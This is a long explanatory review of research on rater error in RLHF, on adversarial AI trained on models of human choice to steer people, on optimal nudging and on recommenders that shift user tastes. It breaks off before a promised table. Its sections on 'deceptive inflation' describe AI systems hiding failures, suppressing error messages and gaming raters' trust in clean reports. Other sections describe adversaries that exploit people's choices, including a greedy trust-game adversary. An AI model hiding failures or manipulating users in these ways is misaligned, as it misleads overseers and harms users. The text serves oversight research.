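In a hypothetical case, calm raters choose a soothing reply over a blunt one 38% of the time, and strained raters choose it 82% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the ratings, the soothing reply wins 56% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher even though calm raters prefer the blunt one. Checking agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the problem if most of them were under the same strain. Conditions that raters share also make a large dataset less informative than it looks.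 If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.05, a thousand ratings carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no experiment on raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less on people who compare replies. Their audit would look for signs in the replies of publicly available models, such as how early and how strongly a reply validates the user, but ordinary sycophancy could produce the same signs. A more direct test would give raters the same comparisons before and after a shift of distressing work, with a control group doing neutral work in between.

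The evidence that raters favour agreement is stronger. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views.

### A clean report and a hidden failure

Raters can also misjudge an AI's behaviour because they don't see everything it did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early case in which an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and rewarded the wrong behaviour. Chatbot users do something similar when they click thumbs-up on an answer without having seen the web pages it was based on.

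The formal approach began with Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their rater sees an observation, such as a log file, and gives a probability to each thing that could have produced it. She scores the observation by its expected value:

score = sum of (probability she gives to an event × value of that event)

She then makes a Boltzmann choice between the scores. Her belief can be any set of probabilities that add up to 1, so the model doesn't require her to reason well.

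Suppose success is worth 1 and failure is worth −1. When the rater sees a report that mentions no problems, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the work succeeded, so she scores it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The AI can also attach a long proof of success, but the time spent reading it lowers the value to the user by 0.1.

| What the AI did | What the rater sees | Real value | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
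| Succeeded | Clean report | 1 | 0.8 |
| Failed and hid it | Clean report | −1 | 0.8 |
| Failed and reported it | Report of failure | −1 | −1 |
| Succeeded and proved it | Report with proof | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At beta = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the openly reported one 86% of the time, although they are equally bad. A hidden failure also scores as well as a success without proof, so an AI that can hide its failures gains nothing from succeeding more often unless it proves that it succeeded.

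Lang and colleagues define two distortions by comparing an AI with one that does what is really best. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI gets a higher score from raters and makes them overestimate its work more, as the hidden failure does. In *overjustification*, the AI makes raters underestimate its work less, but the real value is lower. For example, the proof in the last row raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the real value from 1 to 0.9. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked, leaving her adviser no time to discuss what to do next.

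The paper also proves a general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If one AI is best by raters' scores but not in reality, and another is best in reality but not by the scores, the first AI must show at least one of the two distortions.

Overjustification is often the lesser problem. The proof wastes 0.1, but it gives the AI a reason to succeed, because only a real success can earn 0.9. Overjustification counts as a distortion because the definition compares the AI with one that would do equally good work unobserved.

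Raters may need to be very suspicious to deter an AI from hiding failures. In another example, an AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1, and can then try to install a program called CUDA. Success with CUDA adds 10 and an open failure subtracts 5. A failure with the error message suppressed subtracts 6, because the user dislikes being misled. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the AI stopped after the driver or hid a failure. Her score is 1 − 6h, where h is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. An open failure scores −4, so the AI gets a higher score by hiding a failure unless she is more than 83% sure that it did.

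If she is 90% sure, the opposite problem appears. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The AI should stop after the driver, which earns a total of 1, but the silent log would score −4.4. Trying openly scores −2.5 on average, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, to show the rater that nothing is hidden. On average, this leaves the user 3.5 points worse off than stopping would.

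### What knowing the belief adds

Standard RLHF attaches the score of 0.8 to whatever really happened, including the hidden failure. A training system that knows how the rater interprets clean reports can attach it to what she *believed* happened:

0.9 × value of a success with a clean report + 0.1 × value of a hidden failure = 0.8

If the system assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as an open one (−1), it can calculate that the success is worth 1. It can then score the hidden failure −1 instead of 0.8, but only if it has the AI's full record, which shows that the work failed. The belief model is therefore most useful when a complete record exists but is too long or too technical for the rater to follow.

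Without the assumption about hidden failures, there is one equation and two unknowns. A success could be worth 1 and a hidden failure −1, or a success could be worth 0 and a hidden failure 8. Lowering the value of a success by 1 and raising the value of a hidden failure by 9 does not change the rater's behavior, because 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 9 = 0.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity. It consists of every adjustment to the values of events that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever she sees, and that leaves values some reward function could produce. If the only such adjustment is zero, her choices determine the values of all possible courses of events, apart from a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect what the AI should do. Otherwise, even unlimited ratings won't determine these values, but the evaluator can state which extra assumption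 the conclusion depends on.

They tested the correction on a simulated rater with known beliefs, using two versions of the CUDA task and two of a similar task. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the AI had switched off error messages beforehand, so it was impossible to tell from her choices that she would have preferred them on. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings left the values ambiguous there too.

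The paper warns about this ambiguity, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the correction automatically. In one of its mathematical examples, some values that fit the ratings perfectly lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the rater's limited view would.

### When the belief is only roughly known

Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity and the error in the assumed belief is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred values is at most proportional to it, though the multiplier can be large.

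Suppose the training system is told that a success is worth 1 and uses the score of 0.8 to infer the value of a hidden failure. If it correctly assumes that the rater gives a clean report a 90% chance of success, it infers −1. If it assumes 95%, it infers −3. If it assumes 80%, it infers 0, and at 70% it infers +0.33, which would mean that people mildly like hidden failures. The inference is this sensitive because the rater gives hidden failures only a 10% chance, so a small error in the assumed chance of success produces a large error in their inferred value. The more a rater trusts clean reports, the less the scores reveal about how the rater values hidden failures, which are the events that matter most here.

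Lang and Forré start from the objection that people don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of events in a computer. In their model, the rater instead notices features of the AI's work, and her score is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how strongly she believes it is present.

In one of their examples, a rater reviews code. She values working code and dislikes security holes, but she misses the hole in one sample. If she notices no holes in the other samples either, her ratings contain no information about how she values holes, and a reward model that assigns holes a positive value would fit the ratings perfectly. Adding one sample with a hole she does notice solves the problem. To use invented numbers, she might rate working code 1 and working code with a hole she notices −4, so a hole must be worth −5. A training system that can detect the hole she missed will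 then give that sample −4 as well, even though she rated it 1.

Raters don't have to catch every mistake. Their beliefs about all the samples, taken together, only need to contain enough information to reconstruct every combination of features that the AI could produce. But raters do have to recognise every serious kind of flaw at least some of the time, because the AI can't learn from ratings how bad a kind of mistake is if no rater ever recognises it.

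Lang and Forré prove that when a rater's true belief model is unknown, it can be replaced by a *covering* model, which can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. Suppose a rater thinks only in terms of "security problems", while the evaluator's model lists exposed passwords and injection attacks separately. The evaluator's model covers hers if the strengths of its two features always add up to the strength of the security problem she perceives. But if she has only ever spotted exposed passwords, the evaluator can't infer from the more detailed model that she would object to injection attacks just as much, though her own simpler model implies it. A covering model works as well as the true one only if the ratings leave no ambiguity under it.

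Covering is a demanding condition because the larger model must exactly contain the rater's real way of thinking. Lang and Forré leave approximate covering to future work.

They suggest building a covering model from two versions of a capable language model. One version reads the AI's full record. The other reads only what the rater saw and must share her blind spots. The developer uses the ratings to estimate a value for each internal feature of the second version, then applies those values to the first. To create the blind spots, they propose telling the second version to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it, or using an earlier and less capable copy. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and don't test it in the paper. Customer-service tests of persona models give a reason for doubt, because describing real users' habits to GPT-5-mini made it less like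 them overall. The method also needs the blind spots to be present in what the model's internal features register, and a prompt may change only what the model writes.

### Raters tested against known answers

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) contains the best measurements of rater error. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with known answers, on subjects such as deception by AI models and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer in committees of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The researchers chose questions that are hard for models, so these figures don't represent everyday accuracy.

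The committees and Sonnet tended to get the same questions wrong. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Committees were right on 76% of the questions that Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. Difficult questions would produce some overlap by themselves, but raters are still least accurate on the questions where a developer most needs them to correct the AI.

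In another condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying and 16% on one about values. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters didn't know which answer Sonnet favoured, so something about the wrong answer or its rationale must have attracted them too, and adding more raters of the same kind would not fix such an error.

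Committees with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes. When they had the candidate answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Google's Gemini helped other raters by splitting questions into parts and filling in the answers in which it had high confidence. Their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. Still, an evaluator who measures the beliefs of unaided raters shouldn't assume that the same people will have those beliefs when they work with an assistant.

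Psychologists have studied many other distortions in judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a research workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list anchoring, the effect of irrelevant alternatives on choices, and the habit of stopping at the first acceptable option. They point out that researchers have rarely applied this work to ratings of open-ended text. Their questions about what ratings measure are well founded, but they don't estimate how much any of these effects distorts a reward model.

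### Ratings from people who haven't decided what they want

Everything so far assumes that the rater has settled values and is mistaken only about the AI's work. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many users start with vague goals that they would normally work out along the way. When an AI acts on such a goal without helping the user work it out, they call this a Fantasia interaction, after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and it floods the room. For example, a burnt-out user might ask for productivity tips, and a chatbot might provide them without helping her notice that she is exhausted.

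They describe three ways this goes wrong. The AI can carry out a request before the user knows what she wants. She can be satisfied with a result that doesn't serve her longer-term goals. And the AI's first suggestion can anchor her thinking, so that she never considers better alternatives.

The evidence for this is limited. Jo and colleagues reviewed earlier research on vague prompts and tested two existing training methods, CollabLLM and STaR-GATE, on realistic requests. CollabLLM often produced finished work too soon, while STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. The test was qualitative and didn't measure effects on users. As a remedy, they propose an AI that infers how far along the user is and leaves the early decisions to the user.

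If they are right, a belief model alone can't correct the ratings. A student who gets a complete essay may read and understand all of it and give it top marks because she hasn't yet thought about what she wanted to argue. Asking her again a week later might help, but by then the essay may have shaped her opinion. A researcher could avoid this problem by randomly assigning some students to write an outline before they see the AI's draft. If these students rated the same drafts lower than the others did, that would suggest that ordinary ratings are higher partly because people haven't formed their goals yet.

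### Corrections that don't need a model of the rater

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also treats human error as a central problem. In the part of AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda on systematic error, most of the questions concern how to organise raters:

- Should developers give more weight to confident ratings, or to raters whose confidence is better calibrated?
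- Does it help to pool several people's ratings, or to let raters discuss a case first?
- Is extra time for reflection worth the smaller number of ratings?
- What should raters ask the AI they are judging, and do they ignore weaker AI assistants or follow them too closely?

These are requests for research, not findings. They also assume that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, so they don't cover users whose goals are still forming.

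Some of the same researchers contributed to *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), which names five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, and their values differ and conflict. Their attention is limited, they are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and they can't check work beyond their expertise. A belief model is best suited to the last of these. It can also represent what a rater overlooks when short of time, provided that someone has measured what she tends to miss. It doesn't help with contested values, because two raters can agree on what the AI did and still disagree on whether it was good.

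Pooling raters is cheap and removes random error, but it doesn't remove errors the raters share. If a thousand raters all believe that work with a clean report has a 90% chance of having succeeded, they will still score a hidden failure 0.8. Majority voting makes the result worse when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. If each has a 40% chance of judging something correctly, a panel of three gets it right 35% of the time and a panel of 101 only about 2% of the time.

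Weighting raters by confidence works if confident raters are more often right, but it could easily backfire when failures are hidden. Suppose half the raters trust clean reports and score them 0.8, while the other half have no idea and score them 0. The plain average is 0.4. If the confident raters count three times as much, the average rises to 0.6, which is further from the true value of −1. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, proposed combining human and AI judgement as a goal for oversight. Shi and colleagues later tested using confidence to decide whether to accept the human or the AI answer. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, the best rule for each still did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than relying on whichever source was better overall. A perfect selector would have reached 78.0% with Sonnet, so the potential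 gain is real, but confidence scores are a poor guide to who is right.

Checking against known answers is the most reliable of these methods because it doesn't depend on what raters believe, but it needs heavy penalties to deter hiding failures. If a developer investigates 5% of clean reports and gives each failure it finds the ordinary −1, a hidden failure still scores 0.71 on average. Open reporting would score higher only if each hidden failure the developer found scored below about −35.

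Some tasks also have no known answer to check against. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI safety research includes many such tasks, and that training on human approval will leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. They don't test this experimentally, but simple arithmetic supports it. If reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones, and an AI makes equal numbers of both, subtle errors make up 89% of those that get through.

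Where known answers do exist, a developer can use them to build a very small model of the rater. It needs only the share of bad outputs that raters catch and the share of good ones that they wrongly reject. Unaided committees in Shi and colleagues' study caught 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one dataset. Suppose they also rejected 15% of safe plans, and flagged 30% of a new batch. Then

true share of unsafe plans = (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.897 − 0.15) = 20%

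This corrects the total without modelling what raters were thinking, but it can't show which flagged plans were safe. It also stops working if a new AI makes mistakes that are harder to spot, because the 89.7% figure no longer applies.

A fuller belief model can help detect that change. The developer can collect the data for it during the same checks by asking raters how likely a piece of work is to have succeeded before revealing whether it did. If they say 90% and the checks find that 90% succeeded, their scores are right on average. If raters still say 90% for the next version of the AI but only 50% of its clean reports are true, the average clean report is worth 0, not 0.8, and the developer knows that raters haven't adjusted their trust to the new version.

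## An adversary trained on a model of human choice and then tried on people

Raters' mistakes can distort an AI's training without anyone intending it. An AI can also search for situations in which people choose badly. If it searches using a model of people, it will find the model's weaknesses, and its success with real people depends on whether they share those weaknesses. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained one AI to imitate people and a second to exploit the first, then had the second play against volunteers.

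### Two stages of training

In the first stage, people play a simple game under ordinary conditions, and a recurrent neural network learns to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next, so its prediction can depend on everything the player has done and received so far.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze this network and use it as a simulated player to train the adversary, a separate AI that controls what the player sees or earns. The adversary learns by reinforcement, and its reward depends on how far the simulated player does what the researchers want. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many for live players.

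Real people then play the games. In two of the three, the imitation network keeps running during the session. It takes in the person's choices and passes its summary of them to the adversary, which uses the summary to set the next reward.

The imitation network is not an explicit cognitive model. It has only three to ten internal units, depending on the game, but none stands for a belief or a goal. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) prefer such networks because explicit models make specific assumptions about how people learn, and so may fit people's behaviour poorly.

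### Twenty-five rewards on each side

The first game comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). A player chooses 100 times between two squares on a screen, and after each choice sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay if chosen. Its goal is to make the player prefer one square, the target, but it has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session. The player never sees what the square they didn't choose would have paid.

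Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the imitation network to 484 people who had played without an adversary. In simulation, the trained adversary drew 76.4% of the network's choices to the target. It then played 157 new people and drew 70% of their choices to the target. Measured from a neutral point of 50%, the effect was 26.4 percentage points in simulation and 20 in people, or about three quarters as large.

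The adversary makes two squares with equal rewards look different by predicting when the player will choose the target and placing the other square's rewards on those trials. Suppose, as an invented example, that each square has 25 rewards over 100 trials, and that a player picks the target 90% of the time on half of the trials and 50% of the time on the rest. If the adversary puts all 50 rewards on the 90% trials, the player finds on average 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. She chooses the target about 70 times and the other square about 30 times, so the target seems to give a reward 32% of the time and the other square 8%. If the adversary had scattered the rewards at random, both squares would have seemed to give one 25% of the time.

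In simulated games, the adversary typically began with a run of rewards on the target, then used up the other square's rewards while the player was settled on the target. After that it rewarded the target only now and then, which saved rewards without changing the player's habits much. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary placed a reward on that square just after they had left it.

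The researchers suggest that the effect was weaker on people partly because the two groups of participants differed. The way they selected the adversary probably contributed too. They compared 18 training settings at nine points in training and kept the adversary that did best against the network, which favours adversaries that exploit the network's own errors. Testing the chosen adversary on a second network, fitted to different people, would help to separate these explanations without recruiting anyone new to play against it.

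They also repeated the procedure with simulated players who follow Q-learning, a standard explicit model. A Q-learner keeps one number for each square, the reward it expects there, and updates it after each choice:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (reward − old expectation)

It then tends to choose the square with the higher number. The table shows how often each adversary got its target chosen.

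| Adversary trained on | Network imitating Q-learners | Network imitating people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network imitating Q-learners | 73.8% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| Network imitating people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when used against the other kind of player. An evaluator who used Q-learners as stand-ins would have found an attack that moves the humanlike network by 8 points and missed one that moves it by 26.

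### Slips and broken trust

The second game measured self-control. Players saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90% of trials) and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no information about the individual player. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation network on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. Players made 11.7 errors on average with the adversary's order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

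The adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people in the training data had made errors more often. It couldn't put them all there, because players would then have had to stay alert only briefly. An increase of 2.2 errors is small but impressive for an adversary that could change only the order. The researchers included only people with fewer than 32 errors, so the average leaves out anyone the adversary pushed to 32 or more, and the true effect may be larger.

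In the third game, a person invests and the adversary decides how much to pay back. The investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any part of them. The amount triples on the way, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. If the investor sends x and gets back a share r,

investor's earnings = 20 − x + 3xr

adversary's earnings = 3x × (1 − r)

The investor breaks even when r is one third. The researchers trained the imitation network on data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random. They then trained two adversaries against it, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' totals equal.

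The greedy adversary began with generous repayments and then cut them sharply. For example, if someone invested only 4 units in an early round, it might return 9 of the resulting 12 and keep just 3. If that investor later risked all 20 units, it would gain 60 by returning nothing. The same strategy worked in Alon and colleagues' bargaining simulations. Here, the greedy adversary earned significantly more from its 209 human investors than a random partner or the fair adversary did.

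The fair adversary, tested on 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either of the others. It also repaid generously at first, because the players can't earn equal amounts when the investment is below 5 units, even if the adversary returns nothing. Once investments reached about 10 units, it returned around 30%, which gives each player about 20 units. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

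These results are good evidence that strategies found by searching against a model of human choice can also influence people, even when the search involves a full training run. But the adversaries searched very small sets of actions. They could only time a reward, order some shapes or choose among five repayments, while a chatbot can write any sentence.

### A competition between models and intuition

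Dan and Loewenstein had introduced the two-square game for a competition. Entrants had to steer people towards one square, using either a quantitative model of choice or psychological intuition. They could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, so a designer with a good model can search them for patterns that nobody would think of.

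A simulation with Q-learners showed why the model has to be right. The Q-learners chose the target 55% of the time under a simple schedule that put all the target's rewards at the start and all the other square's at the end. They chose it 64% of the time under a schedule optimised for Q-learners, but only 53% under one optimised for CATIE, a different explicit model, which was less than under the simple schedule.

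The ranking changed when the schedules were tried on people. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release on the results, reports that the schedule built on CATIE beat those built on Q-learning or on intuition alone. CATIE combines several tendencies, including following recent trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. So an explicit model can be used to find inputs that influence people, and testing how well those inputs steer people is a way to tell a better model from a worse one.

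That schedule was the best of the fixed ones, but the overall winner was a program with no quantitative model behind it, which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They started from the idea that people like regularity. Their program rewards the target on every second click at first, then on every third, fourth and fifth, and later on every fourth and third again. Choosing the other square interrupts the pattern. Across two nearly identical versions, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time.

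The pattern program scored about five points higher than the best fixed schedule, but this probably doesn't mean that intuition beats modelling, because only the program could adapt to each player. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulation, letting the Q-learning schedule adapt raised its score from 64% to 70%. A fairer test would compare the pattern program with an adaptive program built on CATIE.

The comparison with Dezfouli's adversary is closer, since both programs adapt to the player. Dezfouli's network, trained on hundreds of people, reached 70%, and the pattern program, which three researchers based on a hunch, reached 69.8%. The figures come from separate samples, and neither is exact. The pattern program's published effect size implies a standard deviation of about 17 points between players. If Dezfouli's 157 players varied as much, their average has a margin of about 3 points either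 way, and the share of the predicted effect that carried over could be anywhere from 65% to 87%.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. Q-learning can't represent their idea, because it keeps one number per square and so can't learn that every third click is rewarded. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether a few running totals can both summarise past rewards and drive choice. They combine explicit learning models with neural networks, which may be a way to find the missing parts while keeping the readable ones.

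The competition doesn't prove that people were drawn to the pattern itself, because the program also hid the other square's rewards, either by placing them where the target was about to give a reward too or by leaving them until the end. Dezfouli's adversary did much the same. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. A version that rewarded the target equally often but at irregular intervals would show how much the regularity contributed.

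The players lost little money by following the pattern. They found about 25 rewards on average, as many as someone choosing at random would find. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28, and the others found 24.6.

### Nudges computed from the cost of thinking

The same approach can help people. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) used a resource-rational model to compute nudges, or changes in how options appear. In the paper's game, a player picks one of six options, and the colour of a drawn ball determines which of that option's three prizes she gets. Most prizes start hidden. Revealing one takes up to four clicks, and she loses one point per click.

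The model assumes that she reveals a prize only if looking is worth its cost. Prizes vary around 75 points with a standard deviation of 36. Suppose that all the options look equally good so far. Revealing a prize that depends on a colour with a 60% chance then improves her choice by about 8.6 points on average:

0.6 × 36 × 0.4 ≈ 8.6

For a colour with a 10% chance, the gain is only about 1.4 points. She should look at that prize if revealing it takes one click, but not if it takes two. A designer who removes one click can therefore change what she finds out, and perhaps what she chooses.

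The designer's program knew all the prizes and could remove six clicks per problem, out of an average of 36 needed to reveal everything. It searched for the reductions that would leave the model's player with the most points after deductions for her clicks. The researchers gave each of 150 people some problems with these computed reductions and some with random ones. With the computed reductions, players chose better options and used fewer points on clicks, earning 89.66 points per problem, compared with 81.55 with the random ones.

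Random changes are a weak baseline for a program with full information about the prizes. Almost any sensible rule, such as making the best option's likeliest prize free to see, might also have outperformed them. *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023) answers much of this objection, because its computed nudges improved people's decisions more than intuitive ones did. The same framework also accounted for the effects of defaults, suggested alternatives and highlighted information, and the researchers checked its predictions in experiments that tracked what people looked at.

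The game suits the model unusually well because it turns thinking into clicks that a researcher can count. Outside the laboratory, a designer would have to infer from behaviour what a person considers and how much effort that takes. Callaway and colleagues also point out that their model doesn't account for what people infer from a nudge. For example, someone who suspects a shop has highlighted a product for its own benefit may avoid it.

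### Why an optimised input is a hard test

Ordinary held-out data come from the same kinds of situation as the training data, so a model can be badly wrong about rare situations and still score well. Suppose that in 1% of situations a model predicts that people will choose the target 90% of the time, but they actually choose it 50% of the time. This adds only 0.4 percentage points to the model's average error on ordinary data. If an adversary learns to create those situations on half of its trials, they add 20 points. Measures such as completeness and the noise ceiling can't reveal this danger when computed on ordinary data.

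Dezfouli and colleagues describe the problem as extrapolation error. They tried to limit it by keeping their networks small. If the first attempt fails, they suggest repeating a cycle in which the researcher tries the optimised inputs on people, adds the results to the training data, refits the model and searches again. They expect this to converge often, but haven't shown that it does.

An evaluator could follow the same cycle with a stand-in for chatbot users, but each round would expose real people to the most effective influence found so far, which the stand-in was meant to avoid. This is acceptable when only cents are at stake, and the fair adversary shows that a researcher can also test a model by steering people towards something good. But success on a harmless goal is only partly reassuring, because the search for ways to achieve a harmful goal may reach situations where the model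 is less accurate.

A gentler approach is to choose inputs on which rival models disagree. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* tested this method with human participants, and the optimised experiments gave clearer evidence than standard ones about which of three models described each person. The models best described 37%, 45% and 18% of participants, which is also a reason not to build a whole simulated population from just one of them.

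An adversarial search is easier to interpret when it succeeds. If an attack found on a model also works on people, then people are vulnerable to it, even if the model is wrong in other ways. If the attack fails on people, they may still be vulnerable to something the model leaves out, as the pattern program suggests for Q-learning.

### Images that fool networks, and images that only networks confuse

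Vision researchers have compared people and networks in this way for years. They make adversarial images by changing a photograph slightly until a network mislabels it, for example calling an elephant a clock. People still see an elephant, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that such changes also influence their judgements. An evaluator of AI influence needs to know the size of this effect as well as its direction, because people may shift in the same direction as the network but much less.

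How much people agree with machines also depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate how a machine will label many kinds of misleading image, including ones that look like television static. But people can guess a machine's answer without being fooled themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* finds only weak agreement between people and networks, and attributes much of it to educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. A test of a simulated user could mislead in the same way if it offered people only a few replies and one was obviously the expected choice.

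Another method looks for differences between inputs that a model can't detect. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. A researcher can construct two images that produce the same response inside a network and then ask whether people find them alike. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* and found that such pairs often look nothing alike to people.

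Evaluators of AI influence should use both methods because they reveal opposite errors. An adversarial search finds inputs that a model predicts will have a large effect, so it reveals effects that the model overestimates. Metamers, which are different inputs that the model responds to identically, can reveal effects that it fails to predict. For example, the rational program in MindGames responds identically to a bare fact and to the same fact with flattery added. If people respond differently, the program will underestimate a flattering chatbot's influence, and searching against the program won't reveal the error.

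An evaluator can often work out such pairs from an explicit model's equations. The naive Bayesian user in the vaccine simulation ends with the same belief after eight headlines for safety and four against, whatever their order. An evaluator could test whether this holds for people, at little cost, by showing them twelve headlines on a harmless topic in two different orders.

### The same model with another goal

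A model good enough to reveal people's vulnerabilities can also be used to exploit them. In the trust game, the greedy and fair adversaries learned from the same imitation network, fitted to the same 232 people, and differed only in how the researchers scored them. Callaway and colleagues list three goals that a designer could give their program: making a person's decision better, making it better and easier, or making her choose a particular option. They tested the second and note that switching to another is trivial. A company that wanted to sell one option would make that option's best prizes free to see, along with the worst prizes of competing options. Like the factual bot that misled users about vaccines, it would show people only true information.

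Dezfouli and colleagues see their work mainly as a way to understand and protect human choice. They argue that finding vulnerabilities helps detect and perhaps avoid attacks, and that the same method can be used for cooperative ends. They propose no limits on its use. Hebrew University says ethical frameworks will be essential for choice engineering, but does not describe any.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues are more worried. They cite a review which found that, after correcting for publication bias, the average nudge has an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for their program. They fear that companies could exploit the belief that nudges are harmless, and they warn regulators that subtle changes can do real damage. They also call their result a lower bound on what such a program could achieve, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. That is plausible for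 the two-square game, but the result is little evidence about shops or chatbots, where people see far more than a smiling or a sad face and can walk away.

As a safeguard, Callaway and colleagues suggest that designers state a nudge's goal as an explicit formula and give users control over it. A company could still publish one formula and use another. An outside evaluator with an explicit cognitive model could check for this by computing which nudges would help the user most and comparing them with the ones she gets. If an investment app consistently highlights the fees on rival funds but never on its own, the pattern fits a formula for selling the app's own fund, not one for helping users.

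Keeping models of people secret would help less, because the pattern program didn't need such a model and a company with millions of users can fit its own.

The adversary in the two-square game depended on players not seeing the reward for the square they didn't choose, so one possible defence is to show both results after every choice. The equivalent for a chatbot might be to show users the options it didn't recommend, with the same kinds of facts about each option. Nobody has yet tested either defence against an adversary retrained to get around it.

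## AI systems trained or selected on a model of their users

A developer can also use a model of people to protect them, by training an AI system to score well on the model or by picking the highest-scoring of many candidates. Either way, the system will score well because it was trained or chosen to, so the developer still has to find out whether it is good for people.

### A recommender that pays for changing its users

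Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders, the programs that choose what appears in a feed. Training a recommender for long-run engagement can reward it for changing people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The researchers wanted to estimate these changes before release and train the recommender to avoid them.

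Their user model is partly explicit. It represents a person's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, and measures engagement by how well the two match. A Boltzmann choice rule predicts clicks from preferences. Nobody knows how the preferences change over time, so a neural network learns this from records of what past users saw and clicked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose some items, sample a click from the user model, add that click to the user's history, and repeat.

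People's preferences also change on their own, so the method needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues define natural change as what would happen if the feed showed random items. They then train the recommender on the sum of three scores: engagement judged by the user's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had with the random feed. A recommender that turns a cooking fan into a gambling fan does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

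They tested this on simulated users who drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, which made them more profitable and gave the recommender an incentive to manipulate. The table compares true scores with the learned user model's estimates for two recommenders trained entirely on that model.

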